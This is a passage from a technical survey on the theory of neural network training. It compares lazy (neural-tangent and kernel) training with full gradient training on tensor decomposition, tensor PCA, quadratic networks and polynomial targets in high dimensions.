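| Order l | Rank r | Accuracy ε | Dimension d where the counts meet | Components at that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 490 | 4 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 37,000 | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
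| 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.3 million | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 2,900 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 68,000 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |

Ignoring ε and the logarithm, r^(2.5l) is smaller than d^(l−1) only if r is below d^((l−1)/(2.5l)). For cubic targets, this limit on the rank is about d^0.27, or about 40 when d is one million.

Full training may need fewer components than this, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number and the proof is loose in several places. But because that number is so large, the theorem separates full from lazy training only for very large d and very small r.

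Other methods are better at decomposing tensors. Wang and colleagues point out that spectral algorithms, which work with eigenvectors of matrices built from the tensor, can find a decomposition with about r^(l−1) components. For r = 2 and l = 3 that is about 4. If the target's vectors are linearly independent, a method from 1970 recovers the r components exactly. The gradient descent result is interesting because it shows that a method of this kind can exploit low rank, which a linearised model provably cannot do.

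### Orthogonal targets, one component at a time

The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers only the sum T, not whether the model's individual components end up matching the target's. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition* that the components do match when the target's vectors are perpendicular to one another and l = 4.

The experiment used d = 10 and five true components, each 1.2 times as large as the next. The model had 50 components with a starting length of 10⁻¹⁵. Under gradient flow, the loss alternated between flat stretches and drops. At each drop the model fitted another true component, starting with the largest. Classical algorithms are designed to fit components one at a time. They find the best rank-one fit, subtract it and repeat, a procedure known as deflation.

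The growth equation explains the order. Let aᵢ be the size of the true component along coordinate i, and let qᵢ be the squared share of a model component's direction that lies along that coordinate. While the model is still tiny, the squared length along coordinate i grows at the relative rate

8aᵢqᵢ − 4Σⱼaⱼqⱼ².

The second term is the same for every i, so the coordinate with the largest aᵢqᵢ comes to dominate. A single model component therefore need not align with the largest true component. If two true components have sizes 1.2 and 1.0, and a model component starts with shares of 0.010 and 0.013 along them, the products are 0.0120 and 0.0130, and it aligns with the smaller one. With many model components, though, some start with an unusually large share along each true component, and among these, the ones that start with a large share along a larger true component tend to align first.

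Ge and colleagues require a number of components polynomial in d, partly because of the need for lucky starts. Their theorem therefore has a worse dependence on dimension than the log d of Wang and colleagues, but it describes training in much more detail. They also add a small regulariser and, in the middle of each epoch, restart every component that is still short. These changes make the proof possible without altering the behaviour they observed.

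The orthogonality assumption matters because, for general tensors, they found that two large components pointing in the same direction can later split into two directions. A greedy procedure that fits one component at a time would never do this.

### Plain gradient flow from a vanishing start

In November 2026 Yarotsky and colleagues removed the modifications and studied ordinary gradient flow, with no regulariser or restarts, for any order l ≥ 3. They use the model from their study of lazy training, where each component is a product of l separate vectors and the starting entries have standard deviation ς. The target is a sum of d such products, with the vectors in each position perpendicular to one another. The theorem describes the limit as ς goes to zero with m and d fixed.

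In this limit, training matches model components to target terms. Each pair of a component and a term has a growth time, which is how long the component would take to grow to full size on that term if nothing else were present. This time depends on the random start and is shorter for larger terms. In order from the shortest growth time to the longest, each pair's component fits its term unless either is already matched.

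In an example with two components and two terms, A and B, component 1 has clock times 2 for A and 3 for B, and component 2 has 2.5 for A and 7 for B. At time 2, component 1 learns A. This cancels component 2's clock for A and component 1's clock for B, so the model learns B only at time 7, through component 2. The loss is a staircase with drops at times 2 and 7.

If m is at least d, the components learn every term and the loss goes to zero. If m is smaller, they learn exactly m terms, not necessarily the m largest. So d components are enough to fit the target, and no smaller number can represent it.

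The identity tensor, which Yarotsky and colleagues used in the earlier study, is a target of this kind. For l = 3 and d = 100, lazy training needs many times 10,000 components to fit it, while training from vanishingly small starting weights needs 100. Both use the same model and algorithm, and differ only in the number of components and the scale of the starting weights.

Extra components still help, because the model fits the last few terms sooner. When all terms have equal size and d is large, a model with m = 2d has less than 1% of its loss left at the point in training where a model with m = d still has 20%.

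Training time grows as ς^(−(l−2)), so for l = 4 a start ten times smaller takes a hundred times longer, as the flat region around zero would suggest. The theorem does not specify how small ς has to be as d grows. Like the result for deflation, it also requires an orthogonal target. For the tensor x₁³ − 3x₁x₂², whose three vectors are not perpendicular, there is only a conjecture. In an experiment with two such blocks in the target, seven components and ς = 0.005, components joined each block in three stages, and the loss within each block fell to 3/4, then 1/4, then zero. Unused components close to zero seem to play the same role here as the restarted component in the algorithm of Wang and colleagues.

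### Noisy observations and a matrix of parameters

In the results so far, the algorithm sees every entry of the target without noise, so the results are stated in terms of components, not samples. In tensor principal component analysis, or tensor PCA, the number of samples also matters. The data are n tensors, each equal to βv^⊗l plus random noise, and the task is to recover the unit vector v. The difficulty depends on nβ², the number of samples times the squared signal strength. No method can work when nβ² is below order d. The best known polynomial-time methods need nβ² to be about d^(l/2). Gradient methods that train a single vector of length d need about d^(l−1), and researchers had conjectured that no gradient method could do better.

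In *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization*, Ding, Gu and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture by training a d × d matrix W in place of the vector. W represents vvᵀ, so the model has d² parameters instead of d. For even l ≥ 4, nβ² of order d^(l/2) is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and l = 4, this lowers the required nβ² from about 10⁶ to about 10⁴.

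The gain comes from the starting point. A random unit vector w has an inner product of about 1/√d with v, so wwᵀ has a correlation of about 1/d with vvᵀ. The identity matrix, scaled to norm one, has a correlation of exactly 1/√d, whatever v is. At d = 10,000, these correlations are about 0.0001 and 0.01. The objective multiplies l/2 such correlations together, so the ratio between the two products grows with the order l. The identity is useless as an estimate of vvᵀ, and because its rank is above one, only an over-parametrised model can start there.

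For odd l ≥ 5, the method first multiplies one index of the tensor by a random unit vector. This leaves a tensor of even order l − 1 whose signal is weaker by a factor of about √d, and the requirement rises to d^((l+1)/2). The method also normalises each update and halves the step size on a schedule, so it differs from plain gradient ascent.

A harder version of the problem replaces v^⊗l with a product of l different vectors. In *Mild Over-Parameterization Benefits Asymmetric Tensor PCA*, Ding, Lin and Fang (2026) pair up consecutive vectors and train one matrix per pair, for even l ≥ 4. The required nβ² is about d^(l−2) in the worst case and falls towards d^(l/2) as the paired vectors become more alike. At l = 4 both are d², so the asymmetry does not increase the order of the required nβ². At l = 6 they are d⁴ and d³.

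This method is meant to save memory. Earlier methods for the asymmetric problem store at least about d^(l/2) numbers, while this one's memory grows as d² for every l. By a lower bound of Dudeja and Hsu, the product of memory, passes over the data and nβ² must be at least of order d^l. One pass with d² memory and d^(l−2) samples meets this bound up to logarithms. However, the algorithm tries every combination of signs for its starting matrices, so it stores (l/2)·2^l·d² numbers. At l = 6 that is 192d², which is less than d³ only when d exceeds 192.

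## Quadratic functions learned by a network with squared activations

A symmetric tensor of order two is an ordinary symmetric matrix, and for matrices linear algebra gives exact errors where the higher orders allow only bounds. Ghorbani and colleagues derived these errors for random features, the neural-tangent model and full training on the same target. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is

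f*(x) = b₀ + xᵀBx,

where B is a symmetric d × d matrix. The activation is σ(u) = u². The width m and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio ρ = m/d, and the supply of samples is unlimited.

Each model can add a constant, so b₀ does not affect the error. The rest of each model's output is xᵀAx for some symmetric matrix A. For Gaussian inputs, the variance of xᵀAx is 2‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A model that produces A therefore leaves a fraction ‖B − A‖²/‖B‖² of the target's variance unexplained. All the errors below are this fraction, so a model that always outputs the target's mean has error 1.

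### Which matrices each model can produce

- The random-feature model produces Σᵢ bᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, with m trainable numbers bᵢ.
- The neural-tangent model produces Σᵢ (wᵢcᵢᵀ + cᵢwᵢᵀ), with m trainable vectors cᵢ.
- The fully trained network, with its output weights fixed at 1, produces Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ with trainable wᵢ. This can be any matrix of rank at most m that has no negative eigenvalue.

We first consider the neural-tangent model with m < d. Let P be the projection onto the subspace perpendicular to all m starting vectors wᵢ. Every term of the model contains some wᵢ, and Pwᵢ = 0, so every matrix A the model produces satisfies PAP = 0. The model can also produce every A that satisfies this condition, so its best fit to B leaves an error of exactly PBP.

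To find the size of PBP, split B into a multiple of the identity matrix and a remainder whose trace is zero. The identity part holds a share

t = Tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²)

of the squared norm of B. Projecting the identity gives P itself, which keeps a fraction 1 − ρ of its squared norm. The remainder loses directions on both sides, and on average a fraction (1 − ρ)² survives. The error for ρ below 1 is therefore

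(1 − ρ)²(1 − t) + (1 − ρ)t,

and it is zero from ρ = 1 onwards.

Random features do much worse. If the starting vectors have no preferred direction, the error is 1 − tρ/(1 + ρ), which never falls below 1 − t. With m proportional to d, the model has far too few coefficients bᵢ to fit the roughly d²/2 independent entries of B, so it captures only the part of B proportional to the identity. If the trace of B is zero, the model does no better than a constant.

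We can improve the random features by drawing the wᵢ from a Gaussian with a different covariance Γ. As ρ grows, the error then tends to 1 − ⟨Γ, B⟩²/(‖Γ‖²‖B‖²), where ⟨Γ, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This limit is zero only if Γ is proportional to B. Even then, the error is t/(t + ρ), so making it small takes many times d neurons, and choosing such a Γ requires knowing the target in advance.

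For full training, Ghorbani and colleagues assume that B is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. The closest matrix of rank m to B keeps the m largest eigenvalues λᵢ and drops the rest, so the error is

(λ²ₘ₊₁ + … + λ²_d)/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Training moves the network's weight vectors to the most important eigendirections of B. The neural-tangent model fits B well only on the random subspace spanned by its initial weight vectors.

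### Three targets at half the critical width

The table compares three targets at ρ = ½, with random features that have no preferred direction.

| Target matrix B | t | Random features | Neural-tangent model | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues drawn from an exponential distribution | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Proportional to the identity | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

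For the rank-one target, full training needs only one neuron, while the neural-tangent model with d/2 neurons leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. In the second row, the larger half of the eigenvalues accounts for about 97% of the squared norm. In the last row, full training has no advantage because B is the identity, so every direction matters equally and a random half of the directions is as good as any other half.

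Ghorbani and colleagues write in their introduction that full training beats the neural-tangent model by a positive margin at every ρ below 1. This is false for the identity matrix, where their theorems give both errors as 1 − ρ. The margin depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are.

The neural-tangent threshold m = d is d^(l−1) with l = 2. It is twice the number of neurons that counting parameters would suggest, because the functions that different neurons can produce overlap, as in the earlier example with three inputs. With m neurons, (d − m)(d − m + 1)/2 directions remain out of reach, and this number is zero only at m = d. At m = d/2 it is about a quarter of the total, the same fraction that the model misses for the rank-one target.

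Quadratics are the easiest non-linear targets for the neural-tangent model, because when m is proportional to d the model cannot fit the cubic or higher-degree parts of a target, except along a few special directions. For quadratic targets, the gap between the neural-tangent model and the fully trained network disappears once m reaches d.

### The simulation in 450 dimensions

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the formulas with d = 450, widths from 45 to 4,500, and a diagonal B whose entries were drawn from the exponential distribution in the second row of the table. They trained the neural-tangent model and the full network for 200,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent on batches of 100. That is 20 million samples for a target with 101,475 quadratic coefficients, so the effect of finite data is negligible. They solved for the random-features model's coefficients directly, using 500,000 observations.

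The measured errors were close to the predicted curves. At 45 neurons, the formulas give an error of 0.86 for the neural-tangent model and 0.40 for full training. Both errors reach zero at 450 neurons. At 4,500 neurons, random features with no preferred direction still have an error of 0.55, while perfectly matched ones have an error of 0.05.

### What the theorem on stochastic gradient descent covers

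The two linear models have a convex loss, so training reaches their best fit. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that training the full network also reaches its best fit, even though its loss is not convex.

Their algorithm uses each sample once and takes steps of size ε. As ε shrinks, its path approaches gradient flow on the error with unlimited data. They show that wherever the gradient of this error nearly vanishes away from a global minimum, the error surface curves downwards in some direction by at least a fixed amount. From a random start, gradient flow therefore does not get stuck at such points, with probability one, and the error tends to the value given by the formula above.

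The theorem takes ε to zero first and then the training time to infinity, so it doesn't give the number of samples or steps a real run needs. It also fixes the output weights at 1 and excludes targets with negative eigenvalues. More recent work has focused on the number of samples.

### Telling two Gaussian classes apart

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the comparison on a classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a centred Gaussian with covariance Σ − Δ when y = +1 and Σ + Δ when y = −1. The two classes have the same mean, so only a non-linear function of x can separate them. The eigenvalues of Δ are of order 1/√d, because separating the classes would be trivial if they were much larger and impossible if they were much smaller.

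With Σ equal to the identity, the smallest mean squared error in predicting y is

1/(1 + q‖Δ‖²/2),

where q is the fraction of Δ that the model captures. For each of the three models, q is 1 minus its error on a quadratic target with Δ in place of B. In this problem the output weights of the full network are also trainable, so it keeps the eigenvalues of Δ that are largest in absolute value, whatever their sign.

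In their simulation, the eigenvalues of Δ were 2/√d, 1.5/√d or 1/√d with equal probability. At ρ = ½, the formulas give errors of 0.73 for random features, 0.62 for the neural-tangent model and 0.54 for full training. The gap is modest because the eigenvalues are similar, with t = 0.93. For ρ ≥ 1, both the neural-tangent model and the full network have an error of 0.45, still above that of the best possible classifier. There is a formula for the best network's error on this problem, but no theorem that gradient descent finds that network.

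### Targets of low rank and a limited supply of samples

With finite data, lazy training has a second disadvantage. A linear method has to determine all d(d+1)/2 coefficients of B, even if B has rank r and therefore only about rd − r²/2 free parameters. For d = 450 and r = 1, that means determining 101,475 coefficients when B has only about 450 free parameters.

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) shows that stochastic gradient descent can exploit most of this difference. The target is a sum of r squared projections onto perpendicular directions, and the j-th has strength j^(−γ). r grows with d, but more slowly.

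As with orthogonal tensors, the network learns the directions one after another, strongest first, and the j-th takes a time proportional to j^γ. With many directions, the separate drops in the error add up to a smooth curve. For γ above ½, the error after a rescaled training time T is of order

T^(−(2γ−1)/γ) + m^(−(2γ−1)).

At γ = 1 this is 1/T + 1/m. Ten neurons can then reduce the error to about 6% in any dimension, while a neural-tangent model with ten neurons would barely reduce it when d is large.

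For γ above ½, about d samples are enough, up to a power of log d, whereas lazy training needs on the order of d². When γ is below ½, the strengths fall more slowly and the proof requires about d·r^(1+γ) samples. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that only about dr samples are needed, so the proven bound is probably too large by a factor of r^γ.

The algorithm modifies ordinary training by keeping the weight vectors perpendicular and of length one after every step, then fitting their sizes on about m² fresh samples when training ends. In a simulation with d = 3,200 and r = 2,400, standard stochastic gradient descent produced the same kind of power-law curve, so the modification probably just makes the proof easier.

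For a single quadratic neuron, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that one natural method of reusing the data does not remove the logarithm. The method runs gradient flow on the whole training set to maximise the correlation between outputs and labels, keeping the weight vector at length one. When n is much smaller than d log d, the learned direction has almost no overlap with the true one.

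When n is too small, a few extreme samples pull the flow away from the true direction. The flow converges to the leading eigenvector of the matrix (2/n)Σⱼ yⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ, in which the true direction has an eigenvalue of about 6 when n is large. The sample with the largest label alone contributes a term of size about 4d·log(n)/n, which exceeds 6 unless n is at least of order d log d. With fewer samples, the flow ends up pointing at that one input.

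### Targets whose rank grows with the dimension

When r is a fixed fraction of d, even a perfect method needs a number of samples proportional to d². Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the lowest error that any method can reach on average when the weights of the target network are random. Without noise it drops to zero at

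n/d² = r/d − ½(r/d)²

for r up to d, which is just the number of free parameters of a rank-r matrix divided by d². Their derivation relied partly on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) has since proved the formula for the lowest error, in a setting with some label noise.

Maillard and colleagues also ran plain gradient descent on networks with as many neurons as the target. Without noise, its error was about twice the optimum. Averaging the predictions of runs from different random starts brought the error very close to the optimum. Gradient descent seems to pick a more or less random solution among those that fit the data.

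Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours networks that a few neurons could replace. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) explains why for networks with m ≥ d. The sum of the squared weights equals the trace of WWᵀ, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. None of these eigenvalues is negative, so penalising their sum favours matrices with few non-zero eigenvalues, which a few neurons can represent. Kernel ridge regression, the linear counterpart, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which does not favour low rank.

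The penalised loss is convex in WWᵀ, and Erba and colleagues use this to prove an exact formula for the test error. Once m reaches d, the formula doesn't depend on the width if the penalty is rescaled to match. For a target of very low rank, the network learns nothing when n is below rd/2, and n = 3rd samples, about three times the theoretical minimum, suffice for perfect recovery as the penalty tends to zero.

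The table applies the various thresholds to a noiseless target with r = 0.2d, which means 90 neurons at d = 450.

| Method | n/d² for perfect recovery | Samples at d = 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible method | 0.18 | 36,000 |
| Wide network, weight decay tending to zero | 0.26 | 52,000 |
| Wide network, no weight decay (conjecture) | 0.34 | 69,000 |
| Linear fit of every coefficient | 0.50 | 101,000 |

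The case in the third row needs fewer samples than the one in the fourth, even though nothing in the training favours low rank. The network can produce only matrices without negative eigenvalues. When the target has low rank, this restriction rules out enough alternatives that only one solution remains, even with n smaller than the number of coefficients.

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) make this conjecture in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, which also covers networks narrower than d. With weight decay tending to zero, a network with exactly r neurons needs 0.18d² samples in the example above. The requirement rises with width to 0.26d² when m is about 0.44d, then stays constant for wider networks. However, the weights of narrow networks approach the final solution much more slowly.

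These results assume that training eventually stops depending on its early history, which Martin and colleagues do not prove. Their simulations closely match the resulting equations when there is some weight decay. Without it, the assumption fails when samples are scarce. In runs with m = 0.7d and r = 0.5d, the final error depended strongly on the scale of the starting weights until n was large enough to determine the solution. That scale, which also controls how lazy a network is, can affect the outcome even when the network fits every label.

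### Noisy labels

When the labels are noisy, adding data can temporarily increase the test error. Both Erba and colleagues and Martin and colleagues find that the error peaks near the largest number of samples the network can fit exactly, where the network has just enough freedom to reproduce the noise. Stronger weight decay flattens the peak.

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, work out the cost of noise for targets whose eigenvalues fall as j^(−γ), with γ above ½ and at least d neurons. With the best choice of weight decay, the error falls as

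(n/d)^(−(2γ−1)/(2γ)).

This exponent is half the one Ben Arous and colleagues found for training time without noise. At γ = 1, halving the error takes four times as many samples. If the weight decay is too small, the error follows the same curve at first, then rises as the network fits the noise, and peaks when n is around d². Defilippis and colleagues derived these rates by using equations outside their proven range, but their numerical experiments agree with the predictions throughout.

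## Polynomials on a high-dimensional sphere

The width thresholds for quadratic functions and rank-one tensors are two cases of a more general rule. To learn the degree-l part of a target, the neural-tangent model needs about d^(l−1) neurons, and a kernel method needs about d^l samples. Ghorbani and colleagues proved this in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* for a broad class of activations and any fixed target, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

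### Splitting a function by degree

Let the input x be uniform on the sphere of radius √d, so that each coordinate has mean square 1. Any function on this sphere with a finite mean square splits into

f = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …

Here f₀ is a constant, f₁ is linear, and f_l is a polynomial of degree l that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. The parts are therefore uncorrelated with one another, and the mean square ‖f‖² is the sum of the ‖f_l‖².

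The degree-three part of x₁³ is not x₁³ itself. At d = 100,

x₁³ = 2.94x₁ + (x₁³ − 2.94x₁),

and the linear part holds 61% of the mean square. A plain linear regression therefore explains most of x₁³, and only the other 39% is cubic in the sense that matters here.

The number of independent functions of degree l on the sphere, written N(d, l), is slightly smaller than the number of polynomial coefficients. The sum x₁² + … + x_d² always equals d on the sphere, so multiplying it by a polynomial of degree l − 2 only gives d times that polynomial. For d = 100 and l = 3, this removes 100 of the 171,700 cubic polynomials counted earlier, so N(100, 3) = 171,600. When d is large, N(d, l) is close to d^l/l!.

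### How many neurons each degree needs

Ghorbani and colleagues assume unlimited data and ask for the lowest error each linear model can reach. As d grows, with high probability over the random weights:

- the random-feature model captures f_l almost completely if m is well above d^l, and almost none of it if m is well below d^l;
- the neural-tangent model does the same with d^(l−1) in place of d^l.

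These results concern linear models. They carry over to lazily trained networks because, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out, the proofs of lazy training also bound the difference between the outputs of a network and its linearisation on a random new input.

A symmetry argument explains the lower limits. Take any linear model with p features and keep only the degree-l part of each feature. These parts span at most p of the N(d, l) available dimensions. The random weights have no preferred direction, so every rotated version of this span is equally likely. Rotations mix the degree-l functions so thoroughly that, averaged over the weights, the span captures the same share of every one of them. The shares of N(d, l) perpendicular functions add up to at most p, so each is at most p/N(d, l). The expected error is therefore at least

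(1 − p/N(d, l)) ‖f_l‖²,

and the errors for different degrees add up. The tensor bound averaged over random targets, whereas here the weights are random and the target can be any fixed function, including a single neuron.

For random features, an explicit choice of output weights gives the matching upper limit. Neuron i gets an output weight proportional to f_l(√d·wᵢ), the target's value in the direction of the neuron's weight vector. Averaged over random weights, the network's output is exactly proportional to f_l(x). With m neurons, the output fluctuates around this average with a squared error of order N(d, l)/m, which is small once m is well above d^l.

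The random-features model, with p = m parameters, and the neural-tangent model, with p = md, both learn polynomials of degree l once p passes d^l. For the same p, a prediction takes about p operations with the neural-tangent model and about pd with random features.

Plotted against log p/log d, the error looks like a staircase, with a drop near each whole number. Suppose a target has a quarter of its mean square in each of the degrees one to four, and d = 100. The error is then about 0.75 for p between 10² and 10⁴, 0.5 up to 10⁶, and 0.25 up to 10⁸. If a target has no part of some degree, the corresponding drop is missing. For example, x₁³ has no degree-two part, so its error drops to 0.39 near p = 10² and stays there until p approaches 10⁶. The theorems describe the flat stretches but not the drops.

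### How many samples each degree needs

With infinite width and finite data, lazy training amounts to kernel regression, and its prediction is a weighted sum Σᵢ cᵢ h(x·xᵢ/d) over the n training inputs xᵢ. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that this is a random-feature model with n neurons, where the training inputs act as the random weights and h acts as the activation. The theorem about the number of neurons therefore becomes one about the number of samples. If n is well below d^l, no choice of the coefficients cᵢ captures f_l, even one made with full knowledge of the target, and extra width cannot help because the width is already infinite.

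The result holds for every rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one whose value does not change when both inputs rotate together. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant if the starting weights are independent Gaussians, because rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights, which does not change their distribution. A deep fully connected network in the lazy regime therefore needs about d³ samples to do better than a constant on x₁³ − 3x₁. The result does not cover convolutional networks, whose tangent kernels depend on which pixels are neighbours.

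Kernel ridge regression reaches the limit when n is between d^l log d and d^(l+1). Its test error is then close to that of the best polynomial of degree l, for every positive penalty λ below a threshold. The training error can also be nearly zero, because the high-degree part of the kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and fits the part of each training label that the polynomial doesn't explain.

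Classical theory bounds the error by a power of n whose exponent shrinks as 1/d, so it guarantees a small error only when n is exponential in d. These bounds are of little use when d is at least 100 and n is between 10⁴ and 10⁸. The staircase gives the highest polynomial degree that can be learned from a sample of this size.

At d = 100 and l = 3, the rule gives 10⁴ neurons and 10⁶ samples. These are orders of growth, not exact counts. The symmetry argument gives a firm minimum for capturing the whole of f_l, which is smaller by a factor of about l!:

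| Degree l | Neural-tangent neurons, minimum | d^(l−1) | Random-feature neurons or samples, minimum | d^l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 51 | 100 | 5,049 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 1,716 | 10⁴ | 171,600 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 44,163 | 10⁶ | 4,416,225 | 10⁸ |

Ghorbani and colleagues conjecture that when the width m and the sample size n are both finite, the smaller of the two determines the degree of polynomial that random features learn.

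### Experiments in 30 and 50 dimensions

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the neuron theorem with two targets. The first is a quadratic that adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the other half, and the second is the cubic Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ), which is almost purely of degree three. They used the activation max(u − 0.5, 0) and fitted each linear model by least squares, choosing the smallest solution when several fitted the data. They measured the error on 1,500 fresh samples and averaged over ten runs.

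Random features did no better than a constant predictor on the quadratic target, in dimensions from 20 to 100. The neural-tangent model beat the constant on the quadratic at d = 30 and d = 50, and its error appeared to fall towards zero as n grew. On the cubic, it did no better than the constant in either dimension. By the count above, capturing the whole cubic part takes at least 165 neurons at d = 30 and 441 at d = 50.

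For comparison, they built a network for the same cubic by hand. They pointed each first-layer weight vector along a random coordinate axis, gave it a random length, and fitted only the output weights. This network had a much lower error than the constant. They chose the coordinate axes because the target is a sum over them, so the experiment shows that a good network exists but not that training would find it.

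The error of the linear models also spiked when n was close to p.

### Why the activation needs every degree

The explicit choice of output weights works only if the activation has a degree-l part. In the Hermite expansion σ = Σₖ sₖhₖ, the coefficients s₀ to s_l must all be non-zero for either model to learn every degree up to l. Plain ReLU fails this condition. Since max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2, every sum of ReLU neurons is a linear function plus an even function (one with the same value at x and −x), so it has no part of odd degree above one. (Ghorbani and colleagues remark that the even degrees are missing, but their formula for the coefficients gives the odd ones.) The tangent features of a ReLU network have the same form, so no width is enough for the cubic in the experiment. Full training does not help, because the trained network is still a sum of ReLU neurons.

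Shifting the activation by almost any non-zero amount removes the problem, so the experiments used max(u − 0.5, 0). The lower limits on neurons and samples hold under much weaker conditions, which plain ReLU and all other common activations satisfy.

### Inputs with a few strong directions

The sphere is a hard case for a kernel because the input varies equally in every direction. In real data, some directions vary far more than others. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) asked how much this helps kernels. They wanted to explain why kernels did nearly as well as networks on several image datasets, even though theory had produced simple targets on which kernels fail.

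In their model, the input has d₀ signal directions, each with variance v ≥ 1, and d − d₀ noise directions with variance 1. The target depends only on the signal directions. The earlier thresholds still hold if we replace d by the effective dimension

d_eff = the larger of d₀ and d/v.

Learning a degree-l polynomial then takes about d_eff^l samples for a kernel method, d_eff^l neurons for random features and d_eff^(l−1) neurons for the neural-tangent model. The exponents are unchanged, but the base is smaller.

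The formula comes from the way a rotation-invariant kernel compares two inputs, which is through their inner product. Each signal direction contributes a share v/(vd₀ + d − d₀) of the total variance, which is 1/d on the sphere. The reciprocal of v/(vd₀ + d − d₀) is d₀ + (d − d₀)/v. This is the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction, and it is always within a factor of two of d_eff.

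The synthetic experiments used d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and a target of degree four. For these values, the thresholds are:

| Variance ratio v | d_eff | Samples for degree four | Neural-tangent neurons for degree four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 8 | 128 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| 64 | 16 | 65,536 | 4,096 |

In the last row, the kernel method needs no more samples than if someone had told it the 16 relevant directions in advance.

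Here the two linear models no longer agree at equal p. The neural-tangent model has md parameters, but only about m·d_eff of them are useful. In the last row, it has 4.2 million parameters across 4,096 neurons, while the random-feature model reaches the same degree with about 65,536 parameters.

For the original non-linear network, Ghorbani and colleagues prove that about d₀^(l−1) neurons are enough at any v, because all the weight vectors can lie in the signal subspace. That is 4,096 neurons in every row of the table. The gap between the network and its linearisation is very large at v = 1 and closes once v reaches d/d₀. The theorem is about the best possible network, not one found by training.

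They did train networks in the experiments. These networks beat both linear models, and their error depended much less on v. When they plotted the linear models' errors against the number of useful parameters, measured in powers of d_eff, the curves for different v nearly coincided. The same happened to the test error of tangent kernel regression when they measured n in powers of d_eff. The trained network's test error also rose as v fell, though more slowly, and they don't explain why.

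They then tested the idea on images, whose variance lies mostly in the low spatial frequencies. Adding noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, spreads the variance more evenly and so raises the effective dimension. Without noise, a two-layer network and its linear counterparts with the same number of parameters had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the linear models lost accuracy rapidly, while the network lost much less. They also replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, which removes the part of the target that lies in the high-variance directions. The kernels again lost accuracy faster than the networks, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

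### Inputs whose variance falls off gradually

Real data seldom divide cleanly into strong and weak directions. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose variance in the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−γ). The effective dimension, again the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction, grows as d^(1−γ) when γ is below 1 and stays bounded when γ is above 1. At d = 100 and γ = ½, it is 18.6.

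They show that each eigenvalue of the kernel is, up to a constant factor, a product of input variances. With the total variance set to 1, the function that multiplies directions 1, 1 and 4, for example, has an eigenvalue of about (variance of direction 1)² × (variance of direction 4). For γ below 1, regression learns a function roughly once n exceeds the reciprocal of its eigenvalue. On the sphere, every variance is 1/d, so all functions of degree three have eigenvalues of order d^(−3) and regression learns them together at about d³ samples. With unequal variances, the eigenvalues of each degree spread out. The smallest of degree l is of order d^(−l) and the largest of degree l + 1 is of order d^(−(1−γ)(l+1)), so neighbouring degrees overlap once γ exceeds 1/(l + 1), which is ½ for linear and quadratic functions.

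Wortsman and Loureiro concluded that the effective dimension determines how many samples are needed. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, show that whether this holds depends on the target. If the target lies mostly in the strong directions, learning its degree-l part takes about d^(l(1−γ)) samples. If its coefficients fall off too slowly across directions, learning that part still takes on the order of d^l samples for any γ below 1.

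For a cubic in one coordinate, with d = 100 and γ = ½, the reciprocal of the eigenvalue is about 6,400 for the strongest coordinate and 6.4 million for the weakest. With equal variances it would be a million, so unequal variances make the first target easier to learn and the second harder. For a cubic in a random direction, Rizzi and colleagues find no improvement in the order of growth on average. Their results for targets of this kind assume that we can treat the kernel's eigenfunctions as Hermite polynomials of the inputs, an assumption they support with numerical evidence.

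Unlike the error due to a missing part of the target, the error due to label noise still peaks when n is near a whole power of d, even for targets that regression learns from far fewer samples. These peaks flatten as γ approaches 1. Once γ exceeds 1, the staircase disappears for targets in the strong directions, and their error falls as a smooth power of n.

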